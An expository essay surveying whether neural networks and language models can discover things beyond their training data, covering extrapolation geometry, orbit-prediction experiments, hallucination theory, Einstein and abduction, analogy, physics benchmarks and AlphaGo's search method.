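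"Beyond the training data" has at least three meanings. A new case can lie outside the region that the training examples enclose, come from a kind of situation the examples did not cover, or require a concept missing from the data. Neural networks go beyond their data in the first sense all the time. The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed, and missing concepts are the most serious obstacle.

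### Outside the convex hull

The geometric definition uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band takes when stretched around nails in a board. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when the point falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 dimensions, one for each of the three colour values in each pixel.

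For example, suppose each data point is a list of 100 independent numbers from the standard bell curve, so its distance from the centre is about √100 = 10. A new point can be inside the hull only if some training point is at least as far out, measured along the line from the centre through the new point. Otherwise a plane just short of the new point would separate it from the whole training set. A training point's position along any one direction follows the standard bell curve, so the chance that it exceeds 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The training set would therefore need about 10²³ points before it was likely to contain even one that far out, and enclosing the new point would take more.

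Balestriero and his colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training set goes to zero if the set has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points. With d = 100 that is about 10¹³ points, and the argument about the flat wall implies that the number actually needed is far higher.

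They also checked real images. A trained network turned each ImageNet picture into 512 numbers, and they picked some of these at random. With 10 of the numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Even when data lie on a one-dimensional curve, the training set must be exponentially large for new points to fall inside its hull if the curve winds through many dimensions.

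*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also places test images outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

The claim that models only interpolate is false in this sense. But an image classifier extrapolates whenever it recognises a dog in a new photograph, and nobody would call that a discovery. The sceptics' claim therefore has to be about unfamiliar situations or missing concepts.

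### Outside the training distribution

A more useful test is whether a model still works when the situation changes, such as on a new task that depends on the same facts as its training task. In astronomy, for example, Kepler's ellipses predicted where planets would be, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

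They then gave the model a second task. A planet of mass m₂ at distance r from a star of mass m₁ feels a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it a little further, to output this force. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and the model had to fill in the rest. A model that had worked out Newton's mechanics in order to predict orbits should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor.

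They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law of gravity that the model's answers implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the answers gave five different laws.

| Sample | Implied force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
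| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was feasible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The search could use sines, cosines and exponentials, so it would probably have returned a different strange formula each time even if the model's forces were simply noisy. Force was also hard to infer, because a planet's own mass, m₂, hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so one can't work it out from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding two force values from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data.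 They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The law it implied, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

In another test, which did not involve force, they fine-tuned the model separately on 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a made-up quantity that depended only on the masses, relative positions and velocities. The resulting models often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. This is better evidence that fine-tuning did not draw on Newton's mechanics.

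They also tried three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the coordinates of a planet and ten force values labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although the training data of all three models certainly covered Newton's law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now several generations old.

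Two papers from February 2026 challenge the main result. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the fine-tuning damaged what the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, fitting only a linear formula to its internal activity. This recovered the inverse-square law on simulations whose settings, such as the star's mass or the strength of gravity, lay outside the training range. Across their tests, the correlation between such readings and the true values could exceed 0.90, but fine-tuning could reduce it to about 0.05. They found that fine-tuning discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and left the model relying on constants such as mass. That would explain why most of the formulas in the table contain a mass but no distance.

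This is a real but limited success outside the training distribution. The group also tested networks on simulated gases. In a turbulent layer, their method gave energy as 1.48 times pressure, where the true factor is 1.5, but the individual energy estimates were off by 37% on average. The method failed on a simulated supernova, which the networks had not learned to predict well.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original model did not learn Newton's mechanics and blame its design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu's group used plain coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. With these changes, two transformers encoded the physics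 almost perfectly: one that saw 100 past positions encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit, much as Kepler described it, and one that saw only the last two encoded the gravitational force.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so with only two positions to go on, predicting the third accurately amounts to computing the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more.

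The ellipse-fitting transformer made better predictions because it used many points, which made it less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction won't move a model from Kepler's method to Newton's if Kepler's predicts better.

Djajadikerta's claim that the model in the orbit experiment acquired no representation of gravity now looks too strong. But Djajadikerta also allowed that such models might contain patterns that point beyond current theories, which people would have to extract by deliberate study. Extracting them is the hard part, since both groups found the force inside their networks because they knew to look for it. Liu's group acknowledges that an automated physicist would need some way to search without knowing the answer.

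### Outside the recorded vocabulary

A model can learn every pattern in a set of records and still miss the explanation if the records leave out the relevant variable. For example, William Farr's figures on the London cholera outbreak of 1849 showed that deaths fell with height above the Thames. The pattern was real, because low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated river. But Farr had organised the data around air quality, and the figures were equally consistent with foul air and foul water as the cause.

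If air and water both get worse towards the river, a theory that blames the air for cholera and a theory that blames the water predict the same deaths in every district. More data of the same kind would not have shown which was right. Testing them requires a place where bad air and bad water don't occur together, such as low-lying houses with clean water. The London physician John Snow found one in 1854, in an area where two companies supplied different water to houses in the same streets. He still had not identified the microbe responsible.

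A model trained on the books of 1849 would have been less confined than one trained on Farr's tables. The idea behind germ theory was already in print, so a language model could have proposed it for cholera. Researchers are now running such experiments with vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date.

Numerical records can also point to something that nobody recorded. Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units of heredity by counting pea plants, without ever seeing a gene. He used abduction, which means inferring an unseen cause because it would explain a surprising fact. His example counts against Djajadikerta's argument that a model trained on animal breeders' records would predict offspring well but never discover the gene. But Mendel's ratios suggested discrete units much more strongly than Farr's gradient suggested a microbe, and he had chosen the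 crosses that made the ratios visible, which a model with a fixed set of records can't do.

Models can also get around a missing concept by using raw recordings, such as photographs. *Science in the Age of Algorithms* (2025), by Mullainathan and Rambachan, who also worked on the orbit experiment, describes a model that predicted from defendants' mugshots whether judges would release them before trial. It did far better than models that used the standard coded facts about defendants. The researchers then generated images to illustrate what the model had picked up. People who were shown the images named traits such as "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", which earlier research had not considered.

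The pixels contained the variables even though no dataset had a column for them. As with Krenn's program for quantum experiments, people supplied the concept for what the machine found. But this only works for things that the instrument captures, so an ordinary photograph of London in 1849 would not have shown the cholera bacterium.

### Facts that appear only once

If the necessary concepts are available, one can ask how often a model should be expected to state something new and true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that this depends on the number of "monofacts", which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

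The theory starts from the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. For example, ten documents might each state one fact, with fact A appearing three times, B and C twice each, and D, E and F once each. Three of the ten documents state a fact that appears nowhere else, so the estimate is 3/10. The reasoning is that if we remove one document at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its fact is new only if none of the other nine state it, which is true of three documents in ten.

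In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. In the example, a model whose probabilities match the world's would have to put roughly 30% of its probability on statements it has not seen. If, as they assumed, nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

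That assumption also makes discovery practically impossible, so Uzunoglu and colleagues replace it. They divide the unseen statements into a frontier of plausible conjectures and a much larger set of arbitrary statements, which are nearly all false. Given the training data, each conjecture on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. A discovery is a conjecture that turns out to be true.

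The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations therefore depends on how likely the model's conjectures are to be true. If that probability averages γ, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false conjecture, or hallucination. That is one discovery at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9, but the results at γ = 0.9 are safe and incremental. At γ = 0.01, the model makes 99 false conjectures for each discovery. Ideas that could start a new paradigm presumably have a γ near this low value, since they tend to look improbable by the standards of the existing paradigm.

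The theory also limits the share of a model's output that consists of discoveries. Leaving out the terms for error, the expected share D satisfies

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

where μ is the monofact rate and ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ = 0.3 from the example, and with α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4 as made-up values, between 1.8% and 15% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

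The assumptions are strong: each document states one fact, the training documents contain no falsehoods, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Both limits loosen when the model is miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match real frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate.

A more important assumption for paradigms is that the theory starts from a finite list of possible statements and counts a statement as true only if it could appear in documents like those in the training set. A claim that needs a concept missing from the list is neither a discovery nor a hallucination under the theory, so the limits don't apply to a problem like Farr's.

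The experiments support the direction of the effect. The researchers trained two openly available models on materials in a database from November 2024, varying the share of monofacts, here examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. They then asked for the formulas of materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For one of the models, raising the monofact share from 0 to 100% increased the success rate from 21.3% to 27.8%, where success meant that at least one of 16 attempts was exactly right. The trend also held for edits to DNA sequences, and when the researchers kept the variety of the training set fixed. It disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times, and this repetition also worsened calibration at high monofact rates.

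But the models achieved most of this success even with no monofacts, where the upper limit would be zero apart from the error terms. This is probably because they had learned a great deal of chemistry before this training. The prompts also gave the material's properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. So the experiments show that monofacts help, but not that they set the limit on what a model can discover.

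### Search with a checker

These limits apply to a single attempt, but many current systems generate large numbers of candidates and keep those that pass a check. If a fraction D of attempts produce discoveries, the chance of at least one discovery in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − D)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires 165 attempts when D is 1.8%, and about three million when D is one in a million.

A reliable checker filters out the model's hallucinations, so they only add checking work, but it does not improve the exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations in what the model generates. At γ = 0.01, the system has to check about 100 conjectures for each discovery, which is far more practical in mathematics than in a laboratory. The limit on a single attempt still holds, but the system's total number of discoveries now depends mostly on how many candidates it can check.

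Search still can't find a statement that the model gives zero probability, and it needs a way to tell which results are discoveries. The materials experiment scored the 16 attempts against a known answer, which a researcher working on an open problem doesn't have.

A system that trains on the candidates that passed changes more than one that only samples repeatedly. Its training data are no longer the original set, so an estimate based on that set no longer applies. Self-play in games takes this furthest, because the program generates all of its own data.

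## From an anomaly to a new principle

A system that generates and checks candidates can only find a theory it is able to propose. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped build the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, has made the strongest argument that language models cannot propose new theories at all. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented general relativity.

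The title refers to a diagram that Einstein drew in 1952 for his friend Maurice Solovine. Sense experience is at the bottom and the axioms of a theory are at the top. Scientists deduce predictions from the axioms and compare them with experience. But no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, and Einstein drew that step as a jump.

### Peirce's three inferences

Zahavy describes the jump using the terms of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who classified inferences by their starting points and conclusions and used a bag of beans as his example.

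- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans came from the bag and they are white, so probably all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction goes from a rule and a surprising result to a case. All the beans in the bag are white, and the beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

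Only deduction guarantees its conclusion, while abduction produces a guess worth testing. Zahavy also uses "abduction" for inventing a new rule to explain a result, which is usually much harder than picking a cause that existing rules allow.

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory can explain. At that rate, the excess would take about three million years to add up to one full turn. Astronomers first tried to explain it while keeping Newton's theory, by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, whose gravity would pull on Mercury. Einstein eventually explained the same 43 arcseconds with a new theory of gravity.

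### Einstein's route to relativity

Special relativity came first, in competition with Lorentz's theory. If light travelled through an ether, the earth's motion through it should affect how long light takes to cover a given distance. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling along two perpendicular arms. If each arm has length L, light travels at speed c and the earth moves through the ether at speed v, the round trip takes

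(2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the motion, and (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it.

Light should take slightly longer to make a round trip along the direction of the earth's motion through the ether than to make one of equal length across it, but the experiment found no difference. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which would make the two times equal. The earth would shrink by one part in 200 million, or about six centimetres across its diameter.

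Einstein started instead from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light. The shrinkage follows from these, and so does a rule for time. If one observer assigns an event the time t and position x, an observer moving at speed v assigns it the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²).

Lorentz and the mathematician Henri Poincaré already had this equation, but they treated t′ as a fictitious time that helped with calculations. Einstein's new idea in 1905 was that t′ is the time moving clocks actually show. At 60% of the speed of light, for instance, a moving clock advances eight hours while clocks at rest advance ten. Djajadikerta thinks Einstein's version won because it was more fruitful, leading among other things to the equivalence of mass and energy.

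General relativity began with a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Newton's theory also left an old coincidence unexplained. The force of gravity on a body is proportional to its gravitational mass m₁, and its resistance to being accelerated is its inertial mass m₂, so it falls with acceleration (m₁/m₂)g. All bodies fall alike only if the two masses are equal, and experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion.

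In 1907 Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Zahavy retells the later version, in which a physicist stands in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor moves up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would on earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon, at least within a small region. Since a beam of light crossing the elevator would appear to curve, gravity must bend light.

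It took Einstein another eight years to turn this into a theory. From 1912 he worked with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who identified the right geometrical object for describing curved spacetime. They then rejected a candidate that was close to the final answer, because they mistakenly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The theory they published in 1913 was wrong. Einstein gave it up in 1915 and presented four papers in four weeks that November. In the third, he calculated how much extra Mercury's orbit should turn on each trip around the Sun:

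6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury makes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43.

### Zahavy's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was too little data. Newton's theory was almost perfectly accurate, its one known anomaly had an accepted explanation in Vulcan, and the bending of starlight was measured only after the theory was complete. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.
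2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply them.
3. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and he managed it by simulating a physical experience in his mind.
4. Language models manipulate words about the physical world without any experience of it, so they cannot make this kind of jump.

Zahavy credits current models with much of the first two abilities. He thinks one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and could find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. To supply the missing ability, he proposes a world model, a program that simulates an environment in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the elevator's cable. He limits his argument to the physical sciences.

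### The signal in 1907

Newton's theory did have few measurement errors to correct, so the first step holds. But a conflict between two successful theories is also evidence of a problem, and finding one does not require new data. Anyone who compared Newton's gravity with special relativity could see that at least one of them had to change. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could probably find this one, but replies that finding a contradiction is different from knowing how to fix it. That is true, but then the obstacle is no longer a shortage of data.

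The data were also more useful than the argument suggests. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and was simpler than Einstein's. Its later form also made all bodies fall alike. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction. So a system that proposed many theories and tested each one could have used Mercury's 43 arcseconds to choose between them, and the result would have favoured Einstein's.

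Zahavy is probably right that a system rewarded only for compressing data would have preferred Vulcan to curved spacetime. But Vulcan was a reasonable guess, because astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. Deciding whether an anomaly calls for a new planet or a new theory takes judgement, and most astronomers of the time chose wrongly for Mercury.

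### Whether axioms can be deduced

A set of axioms can't, by definition, be deduced from itself, but axioms can sometimes be deduced from other premises, as Yong Zheng-Xin pointed out in a reply to Zahavy. After Einstein published his equations, Richard Feynman reached them by assuming special relativity, quantum field theory and a particular kind of massless particle that carries gravity, and then working mostly by deduction. So the elevator was not the only way to the theory, but Feynman's route was not available in 1907 because quantum field theory did not exist yet.

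The history also makes the jump look smaller. John Norton, the historian whose account Zahavy follows, divides the work into phases and puts the insight about falling at the beginning. Jürgen Renn, a historian who studied Einstein's Zurich notebook with several colleagues, describes Einstein alternating for a long time between two strategies. Sometimes he started from mathematically attractive equations and checked whether they reproduced Newton's law. At other times he started from Newton's law and the conservation of energy and tried to generalize from them. Zahavy himself compares this process of searching and checking to what current AI systems do.

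### Whether the jump needs a body

Einstein's elevator thought experiment seems to be weak evidence that bodily experience is necessary. Everything that happens to the falling objects in the box follows from Newton's mechanics, so an ordinary physics simulation would have given Einstein the same observation. His contribution was to treat the match between acceleration and gravity as exact and to extend it to light. A model could simulate the box without taking that step, and a better simulator would not obviously help it do so.

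Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that at least one kind of abduction doesn't need a body. "Identity abduction" means recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, and a suitable diagram or notation can be enough to reveal this. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass may be an example, since it was visible on paper as m₁ = m₂. Farmer proposes a mechanism and a plan for testing it, but gives no evidence that current models are capable of identity abduction.

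Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, also reject the need for a body. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. He did this without imagining any experience. They argue that models lack a physical penalty for being wrong, since a wrong answer takes a model no more energy to compute than a right one.

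This is unconvincing, because a physicist presumably doesn't burn much more energy on a wrong idea than on a right one. Training can also penalise errors without making them use more energy. They also say that Planck was responding to a classical prediction of infinite radiation, but historians have found little sign that this troubled him in 1900. The data did provide a signal in his case, because new infrared measurements had contradicted the accepted formula. He found a formula that fitted them before he worked out a justification for it.

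Balani and Panda are more persuasive when they cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on whether models can tell when a question is beyond them. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama correctly answered every question about established results but only 17% of the questions that required unfamiliar causal reasoning. Its uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next words, was nearly the same for both kinds of question. A system like that would have trouble noticing which of its failures were interesting. But the model is old by late-2026 standards.

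### Proposing explanations and choosing between them

Language models often propose explanations, and some turn out to be right. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still disputed now that laboratories have confirmed predictions from hypotheses generated by Google's Co-Scientist and similar systems. One could reply that these hypotheses only reuse known kinds of cause, as the Vulcan hypothesis did.

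Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to test something closer to a new rule. In a simple version of their puzzles, there are three boxes in a row. The first and last each contain one object, and the model must decide what the middle box contains and how its contents connect the other two. The default answer is a single object. The researchers then limit the middle box to three objects and require an operation that rearranges them, leaves their connections unchanged, and restores the original arrangement when done twice. The object connected to the first box has to stay where it is, so two others must swap places, which makes three objects the only answer.

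Three of the fourteen models that Shi and colleagues tested gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the added requirements and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. This disproves the claim that models always fall back on the most natural completion. But the models did only a small part of what Einstein did, because the researchers supplied the requirements and the form of the answer. Shi and colleagues say the larger question is whether models can propose the requirements themselves.

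The difficulty then seems to be the one Boden identified, judging which ideas are worth pursuing. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) write, "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space." They think the hard part is estimating how much work an idea will take, whether it will be useful and whether anyone can test it. Good physicists do this by intuition that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. They also persist, as Einstein did with relativity for about a decade, whereas developers train models to give answers that look sensible to most people now.

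### Prediction, calculation and theory

Shalyt and colleagues add that AI for physics has developed in the opposite direction from human physics. Human physics moved, roughly, from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to formulas that fit the data, such as Kepler's laws, and then to theories based on principles, such as relativity. AI programs from the 1970s onwards, starting with BACON, searched for explicit equations, while the best-known recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, are neural networks that predict accurately without providing an equation.

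One classification sorts discoveries into three categories. Category A is a new solution or capability, B is a new equation or law, and C is a new mathematical framework or principle, such as calculus. It places AI discoveries in A and B but none in C. The categories do not correspond exactly to paradigms, though. Kepler's laws and the Standard Model of particle physics are in B, so an AI could reorganise a field without a discovery in C.

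The trend towards pure prediction also looks less clear than it did when they published in July 2026, because language models now do explicit calculations like those theorists do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Each would take a world expert up to about a day. With web access and the ability to write code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for under $3 each on average. Without the web it solved 46.

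The initial score was lower, at nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. When the researchers then showed the model the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it correctly replied that the experts had made the mistakes.

The problem that no model solved was the closest to abduction. It gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, so the model had to work backwards from a result to a rule. But the question also depended on wordplay, so the failure is only weak evidence about abduction.

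Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. They point out that in physics, someone first has to build a theory, ask the right question of it and turn that question into a well-defined calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find dull. They acknowledge that these are impressions, not measurements.

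*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives an example of the missing skill. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain an effect involving far too many interacting electrons for any computer to simulate. He guessed a formula with the right symmetry for their joint state, and the guess won him a Nobel Prize.

A broader benchmark supports the same view. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that require an agent to review the literature, plan, do the research and write it up. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. Reviewers attributed most failures to insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition rather than gaps in knowledge.

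AI may be starting to help with theorising as well as calculating. On November 25, 2026, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that GPT-6 Astra helped develop several of the calculations and proofs and that physicists disagree about whether the theory works. No experiment can yet test it, so it may be years before anyone knows whether it is a new principle.

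### Analogy as a way to make the jump

Proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism is better described as analogy than deduction. Zahavy calls it "fundamentally a deduction", which seems wrong because nothing in Maxwell's equations implies that gravity works the same way. Analogy can be described precisely enough to automate.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the standard account of analogy, structure-mapping, in 1983. An analogy pairs the objects in one domain with the objects in another so that relations among the first set also hold among the second, even if the paired objects have nothing else in common. People prefer mappings that preserve a system of connected relations over those that preserve a single isolated relation. The table shows the mapping from heat flow to electrostatics that Feynman used in his lectures, and extends it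 to Newton's gravity.

| Role | Steady heat flow | Electrostatics | Newton's gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity with a value at every point | temperature T | electric potential V | gravitational potential Φ |
| Source | heat supplied, s | charge density ρ | mass density m |
| Effect of a slope in the quantity | heat flows | a charge feels a force | a body accelerates |
| Equation | ∇²T = −s/k | ∇²V = −ρ/ε | ∇²Φ = 4πGm |

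The symbol ∇² measures how the value at a point compares with the average of the values around it, while k, ε and G are constants. Because the equations have the same form, a solution to one solves the others. For example, at a distance r from a small heater of power H, the temperature is H/(4πkr) above that of the surroundings. Replacing H with a charge q, and k with ε, gives the electric potential around the charge, q/(4πεr). The heater is also hot, but that property does not carry over to the charge.

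William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published this mapping in 1842, when he was 17, and used it to apply theorems about heat to electricity. Heat passes between neighbouring bits of matter, whereas most physicists thought that charges acted on each other directly across space. Since the same equations described heat and electricity, electricity might also act through the space between charges. Maxwell built his theory of the electromagnetic field on that view.

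Einstein then extended the gravity column. According to Zahavy's own summary, Einstein wanted a general version of the equation in the last row, with the curvature of spacetime on the left and energy and momentum, instead of mass density, on the right. So a large part of general relativity came from a mapping that was already available, and Einstein used the equivalence of acceleration and gravity to work out what kind of quantity to put in it. This weakens the premise that a new paradigm needs more than recombination, although the equivalence itself is still a good candidate for something beyond recombination.

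Analogies can also mislead. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson, who modeled the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it like plums in a pudding. The model soon turned out to be wrong. So an analogy, like any abduction, is only a guess until someone tests it.

### Near and distant analogies

Scientists seem to rely mostly on analogies from within their own field, although the famous ones are more distant. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories. Of 99 analogies in 16 meetings, only two drew on anything outside biology. The rest compared one experiment or organism with another, and scientists used them to fix experiments, explain odd results and form hypotheses. Dunbar also found that scientists often forgot the analogies afterwards, so published accounts are a poor guide to how many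 they used. But the laboratories he studied were probably doing normal science most of the time, and distant analogies may matter more when a field needs a new framework.

Language models are now good at near analogies in physics. One of the TheoPhysEval problems concerned a black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper had solved a similar one in five. Two weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got the answer right. In another case, physicists had shown that certain interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can occur, although physicists had long assumed they could not. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (March 2026) described how they extended this result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, with help from GPT-5.2 Pro.

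When psychologists test analogies, they look for errors like copying a formula unchanged. In one common puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and ijkl should change in the same way, to ijkm. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet and stated the new order in the question, so that the letter after l was no longer m. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Webb and his colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles when it was allowed to run code, which suggests that some of the errors came from counting positions in an unfamiliar list rather than from failing to grasp the analogy.

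In a similar test on harder material from physics, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and to work out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models solved 49% to 68% of the derivations. Without access to references, they solved 19% to 74% of the problems with changed conditions. Changing the conditions therefore still defeats some models, but the best now solve most of these problems.

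A system trained on text from every field is naturally good at drawing distant analogies, and the best example so far is the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which used number theory in geometry. AI systems have been able to produce unusual ideas easily for some time. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford, natural language processing researchers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, without knowing the source of either.

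For a 2025 study, the same group then had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, assigned at random and written by either an expert or a model. Reviewers scored the resulting papers. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', on both novelty and effectiveness, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. The model is now old, and all the ideas belonged to one field, but the result suggests that a model's novel ideas can be worth less than they first appear.

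## Original strategies in games

Board games are a good place to test a machine's unusual ideas because a game such as Go ends with a winner, while researchers can take years to find out whether a new idea is any good. In the best-known example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who encloses more of the board wins. A game lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). That makes about 10³⁶⁰ possible games, too many for any computer to check.

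### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow its search for a move. DeepMind trained one of them, the policy network, on about 30 million moves by strong human players, so it estimated how likely such a player was to make each possible move.

The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. To get training data for it, DeepMind improved a copy of the policy network by having it play over a million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had chosen more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The original network had won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program, and the improved copy won 85%. The copy then played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each.

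During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and keeps an average result for each move. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

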